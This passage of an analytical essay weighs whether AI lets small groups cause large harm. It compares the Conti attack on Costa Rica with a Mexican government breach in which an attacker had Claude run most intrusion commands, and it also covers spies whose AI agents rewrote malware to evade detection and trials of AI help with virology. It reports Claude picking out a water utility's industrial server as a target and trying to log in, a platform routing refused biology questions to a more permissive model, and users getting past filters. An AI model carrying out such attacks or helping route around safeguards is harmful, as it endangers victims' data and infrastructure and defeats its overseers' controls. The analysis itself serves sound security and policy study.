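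Conti's exact size is unclear from the leaked files. One manager counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* treats the 62 as one of five or six teams. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) reports 463 aliases in the main chat log, though one person could use several. Conti also worked with affiliates, freelancers who broke into networks using its software and often kept about 80% of the ransom. On any of these counts, Conti probably had no more than a few hundred people, which puts it at the upper end of what counts as a small group.

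Gray and colleagues used Bitcoin payments to trace $104.4 million in income to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk, along with $31.2 million in expenses. Most of the traced expenses were salaries, and AI could reduce those labour costs.

### Costa Rica's national emergency

The intruders entered Costa Rica's government network on 11 April 2022 and released the ransomware within about five days, according to Anvilogic's *Reviewing The Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*, which summarises research by the security company AdvIntel. The finance ministry lost its tax and customs systems. Conti demanded $10 million, then $20 million when the government refused to pay. On 8 May, his first day in office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency, and he later said the country was at war. On 20 May Conti published more than 670 gigabytes of stolen government data.

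Another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public health service, on 31 May. The fund shut down its critical systems, including the national database of medical records. Pharmacies could not fill prescriptions, and some rural health centres closed, but hospitals and emergency services kept running. QCostarica reported that the service had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, 7% of the total, by 6 June. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, reports that 27 public institutions were targeted and that teachers went unpaid.

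The cost is harder to establish. Costa Rica's chamber of foreign trade estimated losses of $125 million in the first 48 hours. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank study (Vergara Cobos, 2024), gives a total of 2.4% of annual economic output, which would be about $1.6 billion. The two estimates agree only if losses continued at the initial rate for nearly four weeks.

There are reasons to think they did not. The credit rating agency Moody's (2022) noted that the government told taxpayers to pay through their banks while its own system was down, and that early reports indicated it could collect the money. Customs delays can ruin some goods, but most goods eventually arrive. World Politics Review estimated that the government lost hundreds of millions of dollars, part of which it would recover. This estimate seems safer than the World Bank's, though it leaves out private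 businesses' losses.

Conti may not have expected to be paid. Heimdal Security reports that AdvIntel found internal messages in which the real ransom demand was well under $1 million. Conti's support for Russia had made companies afraid to pay it, because a payment might now violate American sanctions. AdvIntel therefore thought that Conti attacked Costa Rica for publicity, to appear healthy while its leaders moved their people into other gangs. Krebs on Security reported in May 2022 that Hive seemed to gain the most from these moves.

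Costa Rica's government caused part of the disruption when it switched off its own systems to contain the attack. Its refusal to pay the ransom may have prolonged the shutdown, though paying would have financed the next attack. Most of the harm came from the attacks, and nothing in the government's response resembled the wars that followed September 2001.

### The Mexican breach

In February 2026 the Israeli start-up Gambit Security published evidence that an attacker had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to steal data from Mexican government bodies. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit later reported that the attacker had broken into nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The stolen data included about 195 million identities with tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and several million property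 records.

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. The figure still implies that the attacker obtained records on a large share of the population.

The attacker sent Claude more than 1,000 requests, which led to over 5,000 commands on the victims' computers. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity. The attacker also used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to sort through the findings and produce 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. Both accounts could be true if a request to summarise files did not look like hacking.

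Accounts of the breach differ on some basic points:

- Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a single hacker, while Live Science reports a small group. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* leaves it open whether a Spanish-speaking individual or a group was responsible.
- ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* counts at least ten victims rather than nine, one of them a financial institution.
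- Mexico's electoral institute, which Gambit lists among the victims, said it had found no breach. The state of Jalisco also denied one.

Gambit, which sells security, also had a commercial interest in the story, and it published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Trend Micro, which also sells security, separately found a server that the attacker had left exposed. Conversations on it showed break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. The break-ins therefore seem well established, but the estimate of how much data the attacker took comes mainly from Gambit.

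The attacker came closest to physical damage at the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reports that Claude identified a server connected to the utility's industrial equipment as an important target, although the attacker had shown no previous interest in such equipment. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got further, and it warns against exaggerated fears of AI shutting down infrastructure on its own.

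### How much the AI changed

Comparing Conti's 87 employees with the one attacker in the Mexican case would exaggerate any reduction in the number of people needed because of AI, since Conti's staff worked on hundreds of attacks, negotiated ransoms and maintained software that others used. Conti credited the Costa Rican break-in to "unc1756", a name that could belong to one person or several. On the day the ministry announced the attack, someone using that name was offering $500 or more on a Russian-language forum for access to Costa Rican government networks.

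But even if unc1756 was one person, that person depended on the programmers and testers whom Conti paid. The attacker in Mexico got much of the same work from Claude, so AI seems to have replaced the organisation behind a hacker more than the hacker. Dragos examined over 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written programs, and concluded that AI had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours.

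It is less clear that AI agents make attacks faster once the tools have been built. Without AI agents, Conti's intruders needed about five days to go from entering a network to crippling it. The attacker in the Mexican case got into six government bodies in nine days. Conti also attacked many victims at once, but it is new, and impressive, for one person or a few to keep several intrusions going.

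Attackers using AI still needed skill. According to Trend Micro, the attacker supervised Claude and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction. The attack failed against some targets with strong defences because the AI could not find a way from one machine to the next. In April 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched another attacker struggle to collect data from a Mexican transport organisation despite using AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

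Poor defences helped the attackers a great deal. The methods used in Mexico were already public, and Dragos blames familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and exposed systems. Outdated software is especially vulnerable because an AI model can quickly match it to known flaws. Vergara Cobos reports that Mexico's government spends less than $1 per person a year on cybersecurity, while the governments of Canada and the United States spend more than $30.

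The Mexican breach supports the capability claim on labour, but less strongly on harm. Mexicans did not lose their tax system or their medical appointments, and Gambit did not know what the attacker had done with the stolen identities. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, argued that the same access would have allowed the attacker to erase everything. If he is right, the attacker's aims limited the disruption, not their ability, but nobody has tested this.

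### Spies use the same tools

Governments have adopted AI early, even though they already have money and skilled staff and might be expected to gain less from it than individuals do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to carry out attacks, not just to advise on them. Fortune (2025) reported that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, and broke into a few of them.

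Ten months after that report, the same way of working had spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Its cyber cases range from a Russian espionage operation to a lone political activist.

The Russian operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Their AI agents checked whether security products could detect their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies by learning to recognise their tools, so the spies had to spend time and money replacing them. Automatic rewriting makes that defence much less useful.

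Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran an espionage programme that targeted about fifty organisations. One of their automated processes found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist took from one campaign-management platform about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

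Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models, so the cases do not show how common such attacks are. But they do show that AI has strengthened both individuals and states. A lone activist can now do what once took a team, while a state can use the same tools with better intelligence, more money and legal protection at home. Individuals have clearly gained power over poorly defended organisations, but it is much less clear whether they have gained power relative to states.

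### When more effort helps the defender

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides put more effort into a conflict. AI can increase effort on both sides by making each hour of work on attack or defence cheaper. In the paper's model of cyberattacks, such increases favour the attacker at first, then the defender once effort is high enough.

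An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both sides search only a little, they will probably find different flaws, so whatever the attacker finds is likely to work. But a program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find and fix nearly all of them. After that, the attacker gains little from searching further.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, that the attacker has probability *a* of finding each one and the defender has probability *d*, and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The probability that a given flaw lets the attacker in is then *a*(1 − *d*), and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

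| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Defender's chance of finding each flaw | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% | almost 100% |

In the first five rows the two sides are equally good, and the chance of a break-in rises before it falls. In the sixth row the defender reaches 90% first, which reduces the chance from 61% to 10%. If the attacker then reaches 90% too, the chance returns to 61%, unless the defender has improved further by then.

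AI companies adopted a policy in 2026 that follows this logic. Anthropic, for example, offers its strongest model in two forms. In the latest version, from November, anybody can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against hacking, but cybersecurity organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) supports the general approach, arguing that whether policy can move the balance towards defence matters more than which side is ahead.

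The early evidence on keeping attackers out is encouraging. Anthropic found no malicious activity on the earlier Fable and Mythos models in the cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not reach it. But some misuse may have gone undetected, and all the attackers in Anthropic's report were able to operate using weaker models.

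The repairs are less certain to reach the organisations that need them most. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a later advantage for defenders, but Murphy and Stone object that it appears only if defenders invest. Large technology companies do, but many other organisations run old software and install updates late. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted a second login check beyond a password. These organisations resemble the case in the last row of the table. A public repair may put them in more danger, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and then look for anyone who has not installed it.

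Restricted access is therefore most useful for software that a few companies maintain and update automatically for millions of users. Such access would have done little for a Mexican agency with default passwords. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that tools for finding flaws may help attackers exploit them, so giving the wrong people access could cause serious harm. When users are selected by application, a private company also decides which governments to protect first.

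### Models that nobody can recall

A head start lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model without restrictions. A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request, so it can record requests, refuse them and close accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after the Mexican breach.

Closing an attacker's account may not stop the attacks, because attackers can use stolen access keys. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month, which made the attacks look like legitimate customers' activity. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. But once the company notices, it can cancel the key, and the attacker has to find another.

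No such step is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. The developer cannot see what users ask it to do, and users can retrain it to weaken its refusals. One company's decision to publish a model affects the whole world, and if the company later discovers a dangerous ability and withdraws the model, existing copies will keep working.

This makes open-weight models a weakest-link problem. If all but one of the leading developers restrict their strongest models, attackers can use the remaining developer's model. That developer may simply judge the benefits differently, without being hostile or careless. Open-weight models also help defenders. A ministry in a poor country can run one cheaply, without needing a foreign company's permission or sending confidential files abroad.

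How much this matters depends on whether a stronger model can protect people against a weaker one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that in some fields it may not. For example, a good model may not easily find cures for poisons designed with a somewhat weaker one. The prospects for defence are better in software, because defenders can remove a flaw entirely. The time they have for repairs is then the time open models take to catch up with the best restricted one. Slowing the release of dangerous models and installing updates faster are partly substitutes, and governments can speed up updates without an international agreement.

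### Russia as a safe haven

Ordinary policing might have stopped Conti if the gang had worked almost anywhere but Russia. In early 2022 the Russian authorities arrested 14 members of REvil, a rival ransomware gang, which some observers cautiously took as a gesture of goodwill. Russia could therefore act against such groups, but it left Conti alone. The leaked messages show that the gang had links to the Russian government, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). This does not prove that anyone in Moscow ordered the attack on Costa Rica, but it does suggest that Russia was unwilling, rather than unable, to stop the gang.

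The United States offered $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, but a reward can do little while the suspects stay in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Governments have had more success against gangs' servers. In January 2023, American, German and Dutch authorities, working with Europol, effectively shut down the Hive gang by taking over its servers. States that trust one another can do this without Russian help, but the gang's members remain free to start again.

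CCDCOE records that the United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft responded with technical help for Costa Rica. In 2023 the US State Department announced $25 million for the country's cyberdefence, most of it for a central security operations centre, according to The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense*.

The attack also came soon after the United States founded the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments that share information and try to disrupt the gangs' finances. DW's *Ransomware* reported that only seven of the initiative's first 30 countries were in the Global South. Costa Rica joined in 2023, and the initiative had 68 members by its 2024 summit. Many members have pledged that their central governments will not pay ransoms. Russia is not a member, so the initiative can make ransomware less profitable but cannot remove the gangs' main refuge.

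### Two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the oldest international treaty on computer crime. Its members must outlaw hacking, preserve electronic evidence and help with one another's investigations. It has about 80 members, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not Russia or China. Costa Rica had been a member for four years when Conti attacked, but the gang was thought to be in Russia, which had no obligation under the treaty to help.

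Russia objects mainly to a clause that lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking the second state's government, if someone with legal authority over the data agrees. Russia considers this a breach of sovereignty. India has complained that it had no part in drafting the treaty. Supporters reply that any country can apply to join, and that electronic evidence may disappear before a formal request reaches the right ministry.

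Russia campaigned for a United Nations treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to begin drafting one. The United States and the European Union opposed the move but took part in the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. About 70 states signed or prepared to sign it in Hanoi in October 2025. The signatories included Russia, China, Britain and the European Union, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

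Human rights organisations and large technology companies oppose the new treaty. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not a computer was involved. In some countries, criticising the government is such a crime. Opponents also fear that prosecutors will use the treaty against researchers who look for security flaws in order to report them. Defenders answer that a state may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Much depends on how governments use the powers, as with Resolution 1373, which left terrorism undefined.

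The UN treaty would give a future victim of a gang like Conti somewhat more legal recourse than Costa Rica had. A member that refuses to extradite its own citizen must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors. But a government that protects a gang could have its prosecutors investigate briefly and drop the case.

These disputes are mainly about sovereignty and surveillance, and states would have had them even if only large organisations could hack. Cybercrime by small groups seems to have brought more governments into the negotiations, including some that deeply distrust one another. It has done less to make those governments act against criminals who mostly harm their rivals.

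### Finding out who did it

The Mexican breach poses a different problem. Nobody has named a suspect, so no treaty can compel a state to hand one over. Gambit did not think a foreign government was involved, and Dragos could not connect the attacker to any group it knew. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack. Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable, because AI can make a lone activist look like an intelligence service. This supports the governance claim better than the treaty disputes do, because the technology itself makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

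AI companies' records partly make up for the lost clue. While investigating misuse of its service, Anthropic linked one operation to Russian intelligence and traced another to students in Hunan, China. In Mexico, two security companies used the attacker's conversations with Claude to reconstruct the break-ins in detail. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such records with an AI company.

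## AI and biological weapons: what trials and tests show

A computer intrusion takes place entirely on computers, so an AI model can carry out much of it directly, as Claude did in Mexico. Making a virus requires somebody to handle cells, liquids and equipment in a laboratory. Until robots can do that work, a model can only advise the person doing it. If such advice let untrained people do what only experts could do before, that would strongly support the capability claim.

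Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a tool than without it. People without an AI model still have search engines, textbooks and videos, so a fair study gives those to both the group with the model and the group without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook page its user could easily have found provides almost no uplift.

A written test measures whether a model, or a person using one, can answer a question that an expert has already put into words. A laboratory trial also tests whether people can notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme lacked.

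### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well people and models can troubleshoot experiments. The test has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Three dozen leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22%. The latest models in spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

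The experts' low score is partly due to strict marking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists four to ten statements and the candidate must pick out all the true ones. A random guess is right about 6% of the time with four statements (16 possible answers) and about 0.1% of the time with ten (1,024 possible answers). The experts could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Virologists with a failed experiment would normally have longer and could ask colleagues.

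Developers still use the test, but not always in the same form, so their scores are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, counts 279 questions in the full test and leaves out the 172 that require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107.

### Novices with chatbots

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested how novices perform when using the models. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did long computing tasks either with AI or without it. The AI users could choose among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's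 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy across all eight sets of tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a somewhat smaller factor.

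Ten people is a small sample, and some participants had tested AI models before, but the gap on the virology test is too large to dismiss. The models also often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices did not always know which answers to trust, so they missed some of the help the models could give.

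AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers gave both groups the most important scientific paper, which probably removed much of the searching that AI makes easier. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

The study also tested the models' safeguards against helping with dangerous biology. Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of trouble getting past them. These safeguards dated from mid-2025, and several companies have since added stronger ones.

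### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, another non-profit in Massachusetts, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI.

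Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The trial's five tasks were modelled on the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

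The AI group could use the leading models of the time from three companies, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. It could also use GPT-5 in the last two weeks. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so the filters cannot explain the result.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

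In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it is the best available estimate of how the models of 2025 affected novices' success in a laboratory.

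The trial did not show small gains multiplying across the stages of a project. If AI made each of three independent stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave an estimate of only 1.3. A project can still fail at its hardest stage when the others become easier. One reason for the low estimate may be that AI did little for the task of assembling DNA, in which fewer AI users than internet users reached the final step.

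### Why the test scores did not carry over

The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have caught these errors, but novices had little to check them against. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Some participants also used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so more use would not necessarily have helped. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, probably because a video can show what a careful hand movement or a healthy cell looks like.

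Between the second week and the eighth, AI users lowered their estimates of how much the models had helped them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Those who had not used AI for this work seem to have overestimated it.

The table compares the two kinds of evidence. The two studies had different participants, and the models that scored 55–61% were newer than the ones the novices used.

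| Group | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | Completed the core laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% | 5 of 76 |
| Novices with AI | 28% | 4 of 77 |
| Experts without AI | 22% | Not tested |
| AI models alone | 55–61% | Not applicable |

Still, about one in fifteen novices in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that this success should not be dismissed. More novices than expected could also grow cells, a skill that biologists usually learn from a mentor. This gives the capability claim some support that does not depend on AI.

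But unlike Aum's members, these novices did not have to work in secret or build their own equipment. The organisers supplied the materials, simplified some of the work, and let the novices do the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project.

### Newer models and trained users

The models in the Active Site trial are more than a year old, and their successors are much stronger. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, one of the main problems in the trial. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

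In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models could reliably write laboratory instructions for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling one virus's genetic material. Neither result shows that a novice could follow the instructions. Another RAND report from 2025 concluded that turning such knowledge into a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*.

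Anthropic has tested how much its models help people who already have that expertise. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with Claude Mythos and Claude Opus than with the internet alone. But every plan contained at least one error serious enough to make the experiment fail. When an expert proposed something unworkable, the models also often elaborated on it instead of suggesting an alternative.

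Those trials took place before the models of autumn 2026. Anthropic's tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. In its September report, the company said its tests no longer gave that assurance for its newer models, so it released them with tighter restrictions on biological research questions. This is weaker than a finding that the newer models are dangerous.

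### Who gains most from AI

Some people expect AI to help novices most, because the models are improving quickly and many people use them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing one question and searching, probably without success, for all the pieces of an answer. Models may also take over more specialised work. Biological design tools, AI programs that predict or design proteins and genetic sequences, currently take expertise to use. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that within a few years people will ask an AI agent a question in plain language and the agent will run the design tools for them.

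Others believe that AI mainly strengthens people who already have skills and a laboratory. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet anthrax programme, sees a paradox in the idea that AI helps novices, because people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Cassidy Nelson, also of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks people with advanced degrees in biology are more likely to benefit.

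The trials give some support to the second view. The novices in Massachusetts could not spot the models' mistakes, whereas Anthropic's biologists worked faster and wrote better plans. But nobody has compared novices and experts in the same laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI in the cell-growing task, though all their participants were close to beginners. Torres says it is still unclear whether experienced biologists or people especially good at using AI would gain most.

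Amodei's point that ability and motive rarely occur together also bears on this dispute. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make a person want to use a biological weapon. If AI mainly helps trained biologists, it helps people who have almost never used their skills to kill.

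A small chance that any one person would attempt a biological attack matters more when more people have the skills to carry one out. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 people with the skills would ever attempt an attack. Among 100,000 biologists, there would be one attacker. If AI gave the same skills to ten million people, there would be 100, or more if biologists are more peaceful than the general population, as Amodei believes. This argument depends on AI giving millions of people the skills, which the Active Site trial did not show.

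The two views also have different implications for governance. Relatively few trained biologists have suitable laboratories, and they work in institutions that governments can license and inspect. Background checks can miss a person like Bruce Ivins, but governments at least know where to look. If AI gave the same ability to the public, governments would have to control the models or the materials instead, and would face a weakest-link problem.

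An attack also requires more than laboratory skill. Götting notes that researchers understand the operational side of biological weapons less well than the laboratory side. AI models are already good at some kinds of logistics and planning, so they might help an attacker in ways that neither the virology test nor the Active Site trial measured.

### Five cases that Anthropic disclosed

In the same September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which practicing scientists used its models for work that could support biological weapons. The company believes it was the first private firm to publish such evidence about its own services. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

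Two of the cases involved research that could have made viruses more dangerous:

- In May 2026 a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.
- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting a bird virus to mammals. The filters on the stronger models confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest, which mainly gave clerical help with data and planning.

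The filters did not stop the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the knowledge could also help someone trying to strengthen one. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can be used to make medicines or poisons. Both were part of state-supported research, and one researcher asked Claude to describe some substances vaguely in progress reports.

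These cases fit the view that AI mainly helps skilled people, but like the hacking cases in the same report, they are not a fair sample. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of state institutions will naturally find professional scientists, and it does not measure how many amateurs are trying similar work at home.

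The researchers' use of false identities and foreign servers is also weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because they worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. They would have needed to get around its controls even for harmless research. The attempts to avoid the biological filters are more worrying.

The first case is also direct evidence of a weakest-link problem among AI companies. The request had come through a platform that dozens of life scientists paid to use. Its developer built a system to send biology questions that Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days. One company's strict filter had shifted some of the dangerous work to a competitor, and an open-weight model would have let users bypass all the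 companies' filters.

Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot separate a search for a cure from a search for a poison, because the two may look identical. It wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it can check. That could work well for a known university in a friendly country. It would be harder across political divides, because a private American company would be deciding which foreign scientists to trust, and those it turned away would have a reason to seek the same abilities elsewhere.

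### Warnings and forecasts

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that among the misuses of AI he gave the most weight to its potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He called this danger "not yet realised", but MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

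McCallum described two risks. The first is that safeguards might fail, giving relatively unsophisticated people an ability that terrorists have sought for at least 25 years and mostly failed to obtain. The second is that AI might help to create pathogens that nobody has seen before, and there is evidence that this is technically possible. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cites recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence before the technology advances further. But those scientists were trained, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

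McCallum was describing a possible future, not a plot that MI5 had uncovered, though the service may have secret evidence that outside researchers lack. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5 now has an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which McCallum said is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities".

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best generalist forecasters. Each participant estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

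In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting. Models had roughly reached that level on the test by the spring of 2026. If the yearly risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

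This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts were imagining several abilities together and may have assumed that a model with a high test score would also help greatly in the laboratory. The Active Site trial gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In a separate survey before the results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large gain they expected from AI did not appear.

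That was one trial of older models, and forecasters may err in the other direction about newer ones. A median also doesn't show how widely opinions vary. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a large range of estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak and significant disagreement among experts about how much tacit knowledge matters.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk with a model based on historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a fairly complex pathogen by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean an average of 12,000 more deaths a year. Most years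 would have no such deaths, so these figures imply that each epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average.

The Active Site trial is a rough check on the assumed 10-point increase. It found no increase in completion of the core tasks, but the top of its confidence interval corresponds to a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, or nearly 11 points. The trial therefore makes a 10-point gain look unlikely for the models of 2025 but does not quite exclude it, and it did not test today's models.

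### What would settle the matter

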